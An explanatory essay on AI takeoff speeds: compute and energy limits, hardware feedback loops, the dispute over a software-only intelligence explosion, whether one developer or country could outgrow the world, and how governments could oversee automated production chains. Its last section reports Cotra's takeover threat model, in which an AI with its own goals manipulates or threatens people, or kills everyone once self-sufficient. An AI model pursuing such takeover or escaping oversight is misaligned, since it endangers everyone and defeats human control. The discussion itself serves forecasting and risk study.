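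The limit on chip technology is firmer because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, called Landauer's limit. One joule can erase at most 3 × 10^20 bits. If an operation erases about ten bits, a perfect chip could do 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 in early 2025. The gap is 6.5 orders of magnitude. Only about two orders of magnitude seem possible with today's kind of chip, so the rest would require a new technology. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might allow gains beyond this limit.

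Energy limits chip production. AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought made the estimate, and they could perhaps use 100 times that share. Solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would leave room for about a 300,000-fold increase, or a little over five orders of magnitude, though AI has used up some of this room since then. Collecting all of the sun's energy in space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

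Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill translate these numbers into abilities by assuming that every three or so orders of magnitude of effective compute bring an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Software would then have room for about four such jumps, chip technology for two, and factories on Earth for nearly two. This relationship between compute and ability has held over only a few jumps, and the largest forecasts depend on it more than on any other part of premise 6.

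### Why hardware loops start slowly

An increase of five orders of magnitude takes 16.6 doublings, or about 17 years at one doubling a year. If the pace doubles after every three doublings, as in the experience curves discussed earlier, the first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the whole increase takes about six years. If no doubling can take less than six months, the whole increase takes about ten years.

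| Pace of doubling | Starting at one a year | If the first two take four years and two years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 17 years | 21 years |
| Twice as fast after every three doublings | 6 years | 10 years |
| The same, but never under six months | 10 years | 14 years |

The last column uses Binder's estimate of how long the economy would take to switch to automated factories. In the six-year case, output is only eight times its starting level after three years. Someone watching the factories during those three years would see fast industrial growth, but little sign of the 12,500-fold increase in the next three. Denain and Rivière similarly expect robots that build robots to matter only after companies have deployed many capable ones.

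Sales of AI chips already double in less than a year, so their growth might even slow when a hardware loop begins. Much of today's growth comes from AI taking a larger share of the world's money and wafers, which can't continue once AI has nearly all of them.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology aren't enough to accelerate AI progress, even together, so it continues at about its 2020–2024 pace until the factories have multiplied. Eventually effective compute doubles in months or less. In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down. The hardware loops take over later. In the rapid scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chips and fabs much faster. The hardware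 loops then start before anyone notices software slowing down.

The rapid scenario requires AI to greatly shorten the three to five years a fab takes, but construction and test runs would still take time however good the planning. A long pause between fast software progress and fast hardware progress therefore seems more likely than a smooth transition. People have reportedly done relatively little strategic thinking about such delays.

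### Ord's theorem and generation time

Many equations for an intelligence explosion, including Solomonoff's from 1985, reach infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In Ord's version of Solomonoff's model, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers running on those computers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4, computers become infinitely fast after four years.

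Nobody expects this to happen literally, but Ord shows how much the result depends on one assumption. *Generation time* is how long one full trip round a feedback loop takes. If trip *n* takes *T*ₙ years and raises the AI's ability by *D*ₙ, ability reaches infinity at a finite date only if both of these hold:

- *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + ... adds up to a finite time
- *D*₁ + *D*₂ + *D*₃ + ... grows without limit

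The first condition requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum grows without limit and there is no singularity. There is also no singularity if a generation can never take less than some minimum time, because only a finite number of generations fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

In Solomonoff's example, suppose that designing and making new computers always takes at least six months. The first four doublings in speed then take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 years. After four years, computers are 16 times as fast instead of infinitely fast, and from then on they become four times as fast each year.

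Generation time is different from doubling time. Suppose every trip takes exactly a year, but the gains grow, so that ability rises 2-fold on the first trip, 4-fold on the next, then 16-fold, 256-fold and 65,536-fold. By the fifth year, the doubling time has fallen to about three weeks, although the generation time hasn't changed. Ability never becomes infinite, but after five years it is about two billion times its starting level. So Ord's theorem rules out a singularity in any loop with a minimum generation time, but still allows extremely fast growth. Ord stresses this, and notes that research at ten times today's speed could be dangerous even if it never accelerated.

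For a production chain, the theorem mainly shows which delays matter. Ord puts the generation time at seconds for the software that organises an AI agent's work, months for training a model, and decades for a successor to EUV lithography. The short loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so they run out of improvements unless the long loops also advance. He thinks a likely course is for AI progress to speed up while machines replace people in the loop, settle into fast exponential growth when generation times stop falling, and finally level off.

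Ord also warns that nobody can tell from a few years of data whether a process will become infinite, because that depends on its whole future course. Measurements of *r* are still useful evidence about the next few doublings, which matter most for takeoff speed. He suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

### The dispute over software alone

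Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that software research alone could produce an intelligence explosion within months, even with fixed computing power. AI software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown, which suggests that *r* is above 1. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate *r* at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one at about 60%. Better algorithms have let developers run about three times as many copies of an AI on the same chips each year, so in Todd's example, three years of progress in one would turn ten million AI workers into 270 million without any new hardware.

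The main objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on it. This suggests that computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58. If so, a large number of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

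But leading models also became much larger, so testing an idea at full size took more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of a leading model, each one had become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, and they estimated an elasticity of about zero. If that estimate is right, a million extra AI researchers with no extra chips would add almost nothing to research progress.

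We can't tell from the data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They took this ratio from a report about OpenAI in 2024. The ratio determines the number of full-size experiments in the data, so they acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong. The answer may also change as AI improves. If AI researchers learned to predict the results of large experiments from ones a thousandth of the size, they could test a thousand times as many ideas on the same chips.

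Tadepalli separates two requirements for a software explosion. AI has to take over the remaining research tasks fast enough, or human work will limit the pace. It also has to get more work out of each chip fast enough, or the fixed number of chips can't support more AI researchers. He estimates the returns on taking over tasks at 3.45, well above 1. For efficiency, he divides growth of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86, which gives returns of 1.07. When he varied the inputs across the published estimates, both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases.

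Tadepalli's 49% is close to the 50% that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill gave in 2025, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates compare improvements in AI software with growth in research effort. Tadepalli also warns against reading 49% as a probability. His model leaves out chips for training and experiments, so it doesn't test Whitfill and Wu's objection. Better data on efficiency would help most, because the share of cases with an explosion was zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

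The number of researchers who can work in parallel may also be limited. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to try one improvement before they know what to try next. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more of them work in parallel. If these tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, an explosion can go ahead as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower or doesn't happen.

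Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, doesn't claim to know which case is right. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, and finding the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. His argument applies at least as strongly to hardware, because a wafer must finish one step before starting the next.

Software still seems as likely as not to be enough. The objections also make the production chain more important, since new fabs could relieve a shortage of chips for experiments.

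### What extra chips add if software falls short

Even if *r* for software is below 1, software research multiplies the effect of new hardware. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and AI does all the research. When the hardware doubles, research effort doubles, which produces half a doubling of software efficiency. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, who produce another quarter of a doubling, then an eighth, and so on. In total, software efficiency doubles once for each doubling of hardware. More generally, each doubling of hardware produces 1 / (1 − *r*) doublings of effective compute, counting the hardware doubling itself.

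For a production chain centred on chips, a doubling time of about two years seemed reasonable earlier. If the performance of each chip also doubles every two years, total computing power doubles every year. Effective compute would then grow at these rates:

| *r* for software | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2-fold | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 5 years |
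| 0.7 | 10-fold | 3 years |
| 0.8 | 32-fold | 2 years |
| 0.9 | 1,000-fold | 1 year |

Effective compute for training has recently grown about 10-fold a year, so with *r* at 0.7, automated factories and automated research would together roughly maintain today's pace. This is close to the start of the gradual scenario. With *r* at 0.5, AI progress would be slower than it is now, even if machines did all the work.

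These are long-run rates, which the loop would take a few years to approach. The bottom row is also too optimistic, because training a new model takes about three months, so a developer could complete the main software loop only about four times in that year. But the dispute over software matters for factories too, because the table shows that each additional chip is worth more the closer software comes to being enough by itself.

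### Research or broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think this debate gives research too much weight. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will affect the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs. One reason, as *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises it, is that research and development has accounted for only about 20% of the growth in labour productivity. Another is that a researcher's job takes much more than reasoning. A researcher must also work independently, handle images and other kinds of information, and keep track of a long project. They expect an AI that could do all this to be able to do most other jobs as well.

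The historical figure reflects how little research people have been able to do, so it is a weak guide to a world with a thousand times as many researchers. The claim about jobs has held up only in part. AI now writes most of the leading developers' code, while humanoid robots are still learning to load nuts into a fixture, which suggests software research could be automated years before factory work. But AI's unreliability on open-ended tasks supports the view that a complete researcher is harder to build than a good programmer.

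Erdil and Barnett's argument is mainly about economic value, which doesn't have to come from the same source as AI progress. A software explosion could make AI far more capable before it produces many goods, and most goods would still come later from machines doing ordinary work. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu take a stronger position on the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They consider an intelligence explosion implausible but expect the economy to double every year or two once AI can do most work, which they place after 2045. Both founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, so they have a commercial interest in broad automation.

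### Factories in the main takeoff models

The best-known scenario of a software-led takeoff is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent before it directs a rapid expansion of robot factories, so factories have almost no influence on how quickly AI passes human level. Todd describes this kind of takeoff as going from a normal world to superintelligence in a year or two. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's median was somewhat later by publication, but the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

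The same group, the AI Futures Project, later replaced the scenario's forecasts with a more formal model in *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the model, AI first automates coding, then "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, and then an intelligence explosion may follow. All three stages concern software research. This simplification is sensible if takeoff takes a year, because new fabs would come too late to affect it. But if software progress slows after one or two large jumps, the model leaves out the production chain, which would matter most over the following decade.

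Hardware is the main driver of takeoff in Epoch AI's GATE model. Like an earlier model by Davidson, GATE divides software and hardware research into many tasks and estimates how much additional effective compute AI needs to take over all of them. According to Todd, GATE starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks. The revenue from this work pays for more computing hardware, which lets AI do more tasks. With the default settings, the economy doubles within five years and is then growing at 20% a year. After 15 years, it is 30 times as large, has 500 billion AI workers and is growing at 50% a year.

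GATE models factories as investment in hardware, so the takeoff speed it projects depends on how quickly money turns into chips. Its projections for the first five years are more doubtful than those for later years, because chip supply responds most slowly to investment when fast growth begins.

Todd considers a mixture of the two views quite likely. In this scenario, AI progress slows after 2028 as computing power becomes harder to expand, but AI earns enough to keep investment going. In the 2030s developers solve the remaining problems, and a software explosion begins in a world that already has many more robots and chip factories. The production chain would then make takeoff start from a higher level and go faster, even though software triggered it.

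### Capability growth and physical expansion

New factories will probably have little effect on AI capability in the first year or two of takeoff, because software will improve much faster than the number of fabs grows. If software progress alone is enough for an intelligence explosion, AI could be far beyond human level before automated factories have doubled once. If it isn't, takeoff will probably last between several years and two decades, depending mostly on how much software research adds to the gains from each new chip. In that case, the production chain would determine whether AI progress continued at roughly today's pace or fell well below it.

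Physical expansion depends much less on these questions. It could begin once AI could run robots and factories as well as people do, even if the AI never became any smarter. The first doubling of output would still take around four years from then, and later ones perhaps one to two years each. A software explosion could start the expansion earlier by solving robot control sooner, and it could shorten construction delays. But someone would still have to build the first generation of new machine shops, power plants and fabs, so superhuman AI could exist for several years while factories looked much as they do now.

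## Whether one developer could pull ahead

Fast growth could spread across thousands of companies, or it could make one company larger than the economy of the country it started in. The outcome depends more on how soon other owners can copy the factories than on how quickly the factories can double.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated on a blog whether one small project could improve itself fast enough to outgrow the rest of the world. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for this kind of sudden growth.

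Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its main improvements for its own staff and stays out of other markets until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team used computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had foreseen much of modern computing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools never made his own team radically more productive. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

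Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, had already made the economic side of this argument. People became rich by specialising and trading across the world, and small isolated regions grew more slowly than large connected ones. A group that cuts itself off keeps its own improvements but loses access to everyone else's. Hanson accepted that self-sufficiency was physically possible but doubted that anyone would find it worthwhile.

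In the debate he added that a winner's gains spread to its suppliers, that competitors copy what they can observe, and that antitrust law limits how much one firm can win. This fits chipmaking well, because if Terafab's orders pay for a better EUV machine, ASML can sell the same machine to TSMC.

Yudkowsky replied that AI, unlike Engelbart's tools, could eventually do the research itself. Each improvement would then make the next one easier, and he expected most of the benefit to stay inside the project. AI programs in 2008 had such different designs that what one had learned could not be transferred to another. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Even if each generation of neutrons is only 0.06% larger than the last, output can double in a tenth of a second because the generations are so short. The comparison suits software much better than chip factories, where one generation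 takes three to five years.

He also thought races would become less stable as projects took over more of their own supply chains, since more of each improvement would feed back into the project that made it. But he conceded that self-reproduction comes in degrees. By the time one country has machines that can make all of their own parts, others may have ones that make 90% of theirs, so no country would gain the whole advantage at once.

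Events since then have counted against both men. Hanson thought that software might become collectively smarter than people long before anyone built a single program that could pass for a human in conversation. Today's general models are closer to Yudkowsky's prediction that human-level work in one field would require abilities useful in many others. But sharing has turned out to be much easier than Yudkowsky expected. Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that rivals can train their models on the outputs of any AI a company sells access to. OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of how performance rose with thinking time, also made similar models much easier to build.

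Hanson still isn't persuaded that a single project would pull ahead. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he recalled giving this scenario a much lower probability than Yudkowsky did, and complained that almost nobody was still discussing how likely it was.

### From $100 billion to $50 trillion

A simple calculation shows why the idea is hard to dismiss. Imagine that a developer owns $100 billion of factories, robots and power plants that can make everything they consist of, and that it reinvests all their output. At a continuous growth rate *g*, capital grows from *K*₀ to *K*₁ in

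*t* = ln(*K*₁ / *K*₀) / *g*

years. To reach $50 trillion, roughly the present American stock of fixed assets apart from housing, it has to grow 500-fold. The natural logarithm of 500 is 6.2, so this takes about nine years at a rate of 0.7 and about five at 1.3. The last column of the table uses Davidson's figure of about $400 trillion for the productive physical capital of the whole world.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Years to $50 trillion | Years to $400 trillion |
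|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 a year | 2 years | 18 | 24 |
| 0.7 | 1 year | 9 | 12 |
| 1.3 | 6 months | 5 | 6 |

The first row is the most realistic for a chain centred on chips. The last requires better production methods that Binder considers possible but that nobody has tried in combination. The starting sum matters much less than the growth rate. At a growth rate of 0.7, starting with $1 trillion instead of $100 billion would save only about three years.

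All of this assumes that nobody else builds such factories. If the rest of the world starts two years later and invests $300 billion a year in them, or 1% of its current investment, then after nine years the developer has $54 trillion of capital and its rivals have $57 trillion. If the rivals invest 5% instead, they have over five times as much capital as the developer. A two-year lead gives the developer very little advantage over the rest of the world combined unless it can keep its methods secret.

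A head start is worth more against a single rival of the same size. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start gives the leader four times its rival's production. But the ratio stays at four as long as both sides grow at the same rate.

Suppliers would also take a share. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers at first, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. The first $100 billion would buy fewer machines than the same sum buys today, and the owners of ASML and the gear makers would profit whichever developer won.

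Governments would have plenty of time to react. In the nine-year case, the developer owns more than $1 trillion of factories for the last five and a half years, which would be hard to hide. Even without a ban, a tax that took a third of the new capital each year would cut the growth rate from 0.7 to 0.47, and reaching $50 trillion would take 13 years instead of nine. Davidson also expects governments to have strong national security reasons to intervene, since a company with that much industry could make a lot of weapons.

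### What developers can spend now

Anthropic's finances show how far a leading developer is from this starting point. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing covered in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). At that rate, it would take about a year and a half to bring in $100 billion. But the company spent more than it earned, with an operating loss of $567 million that it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

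The same filing lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, nearly nine times the $100 billion in the example, so a developer can plausibly raise that much. But most of these commitments are for computing and infrastructure, and the money will go to companies that buy their machines from others. Terafab will also depend on machines it buys. Nobody sells a set of factories that can reproduce itself, so the nine years would start only once a developer had built a working set.

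Davidson's scenario for a single company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and a temporary monopoly on the best AI. The company might get the monopoly by automating its research first, and could then extend it by buying most AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors. If the monopoly lasted another nine months after the company acquired the capital, the capital would have to double every month to pass the world's $400 trillion, as nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion. If it doubled once a year, it would reach only $1.7 trillion in that time.

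Davidson originally expected slower doubling. He later added that the scenario should assume the kind of AI that exists just after a software intelligence explosion, which makes monthly doubling more plausible to him. This argument is reasonable for design work but much less so for construction. He calls the outcome plausible but unlikely, and the long delays in chip production are a reason to emphasize that it is unlikely.

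### Countries and trading blocs

A country starts with far more capital than a company. Davidson argues that growth accelerates as an economy gets larger, so the largest economy pulls away. If a country with 60% of world output doesn't trade with the rest of the world, and each side's growth rate is proportional to its size, the rest grows only 1.5-fold by the time the country has doubled, and the country's share rises to 67%. By the time the country has grown tenfold, the rest has grown 2.5-fold, and the country's share is 86%.

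This works only for a country with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson thinks leading in AI could lift the American share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

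No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. But even if every economy shrank to a third of its size, the largest would still be the largest, and could regain its losses within a few years if it doubled annually. It could also cut off trade gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms. Forethought treats the cost of losing trade as fairly small. It could be much larger for chips, because without ASML, the US would have to recreate EUV lithography before it could make more of the best ones.

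The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that rivals could copy the technology. Most of the world's factories and factory workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would earn the most by working with them. Workers in a German plant might use an American model to learn to build advanced robots, which could then build the next generation in Germany. American AI companies would compete for such contracts, so the government would have to block profitable sales to keep the technology at home. Copying by rivals also weakens the argument for acceleration. Building more of the same machines gives steady growth, which doesn't widen a lead in percentage terms. Widening the lead requires better technology, much of which rivals can copy.

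On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks should become rare once AI has replaced the staff. There would be no employees to bribe or hire away, and human spies couldn't join an all-AI company. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The reply is convincing for algorithms but less so for robots and chips, which a buyer can take apart.

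Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks the most likely version of this is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls to exclude authoritarian countries. A company could refuse trades that help its rivals more easily than a country could, because a company has a single management.

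### Who gains from each kind of explosion

In their paper for Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect power to be more widely spread when AI progress depends on more of the production chain.

| Kind of intelligence explosion | Who controls it | Countries most likely involved | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms | United States | Possibly one country or company |
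| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | Wider |
| Full-stack | Also owners of mines, builders, power plants and other industry | All of these, plus China, the Gulf states and many others | Widest |

The last row describes who owns the chain today. A developer that brought most of the chain in-house would undo the spread of ownership, but that would take many years. A software explosion could concentrate power before the developer had built its first fab.

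The authors think a full-stack explosion would favour countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, which can expand industry quickly and have permissive rules. Authoritarian governments might have a general advantage because they can overrule local objections like those Terafab met in Texas. On Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such governments could lose the race to human-level AI but still win the race to industrial dominance.

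China is well placed except in leading-edge chips, since it already builds robot factories faster than most Western countries. But its lack of EUV machines limits how many AI chips it can make to run those factories. Saudi Arabia has land, energy and money, but very few suppliers of machine parts. Binder expects a small population to stop being a handicap once robots do the work, which would help the Gulf states more than China. A state with few people and a large automated industry could then field more firepower than a much more populous state without one.

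The podcast also covers the claim that twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Countries have recently taken roughly 30 years to double their output, and much of that growth came from better technology. An economy that doubled by copying its existing factories would have twice as many missiles, but they wouldn't be 30 years more advanced.

### What outsiders can see and restrict

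Much of what outsiders know about AI hardware comes from sales between companies. ASML publishes how many EUV machines it ships, and the Dutch government can refuse to license their export. A few governments could count new AI chips fairly accurately by asking just TSMC and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Data centres are visible from the air and need permits and large power supplies. Securities filings show who has promised to pay for computing.

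A developer with its own production chain would replace many purchases from suppliers with internal transfers, leaving fewer invoices for outsiders to count and fewer exports for governments to license. A private power plant would remove the need for a grid connection, but the developer would still need fuel and planning permission. A chain with few workers would also have few potential whistleblowers. Governments would have to rely on inspections and reporting requirements instead of sales figures.

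Outsiders could best apply pressure by restricting what the developer still had to import. If a chain has to buy 5% of each new factory from outside, a supplier or government that withholds that 5% can stop the chain from expanding, but can't quickly shut down existing factories. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year and the developer can't replace them, half will still be running after about seven years, or fewer than half if they need outside spare parts. Restrictions would therefore work much better before a large expansion than after it. The developer could also stockpile what it can't make, though spare EUV machines would be very expensive.

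Owning its factories would not by itself free a developer from oversight, because the developer would still have land, staff and a legal home in some country. But governments would be less able to rely on cutting off supplies as the factories made more of what they needed to run and to build new plants. Governments could track this change by requiring developers to report what share of each new plant came from outside suppliers and how long production could continue without them.

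### AI that could maintain its own hardware

The discussion so far has assumed that a company or a state owns the chain, but a chain that needed no human labour could also outlast its owners. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposed *self-sufficient AI* as a milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She means a population of AI systems, with their chips, robots, mines and power plants, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Being able to do all the work is not enough, because if people still built and repaired the power plants, the AI might not be able to make enough robots before the electricity failed.

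Cotra chose self-sufficiency as the milestone because an AI with its own goals might kill everyone, and doing so before it was self-sufficient would also destroy the AI. She warns that it isn't safe to wait for this milestone, because AI could take control while it still depended on people for physical work, and could manipulate or threaten them into doing it.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, gives a median of 50 years and less than a 10% chance within 20. They disagree mostly about physical work. Lee describes a simple delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries lunches along pavements. It worked well when he saw it six years earlier and seemed about to spread everywhere, but it still hasn't. He also thinks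 humanity could need decades to restart the world's chip factories if all their employees vanished and left only the machines and textbooks.

Cotra answers that chipmakers would profit from automating these jobs, so AI would learn them before the employees were gone. She adds that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She expects slow adoption to delay the AI industry by no more than a couple of years, partly because developers could buy or build any part of the chain that lagged behind. Terafab's dependence on ASML and its shortage of experienced engineers suggest that buying or building those parts would take longer than she allows.

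Cotra and Lee agree that the number of people AI still needs would be worth tracking. Cotra guesses that it is now in the tens of millions. If it is 30 million, it would have to halve about every eight months to reach 1,000 in ten years. If it halved every two years, AI would still need nearly a million people after ten years. Lee doubts that the number could fall to thousands while robots did only 99% of each job, because the last 1% is spread over so many places, and a mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody in Chile.

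In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky raised a related worry that doesn't depend on one project winning. Even if many AI systems traded improvements and grew at the same pace, he argued, people couldn't install those improvements in their own brains. People would be like a country in which nobody could invest. Competition would then protect AI developers from each other but wouldn't protect everyone else.

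Binder has a similar concern about governments. Rulers have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some leverage, and he compares a fully automated state to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its people. In both cases, much of this protection would disappear before the last job did, because an AI or a dictator could threaten a few thousand technicians one by one but not tens of millions of workers.
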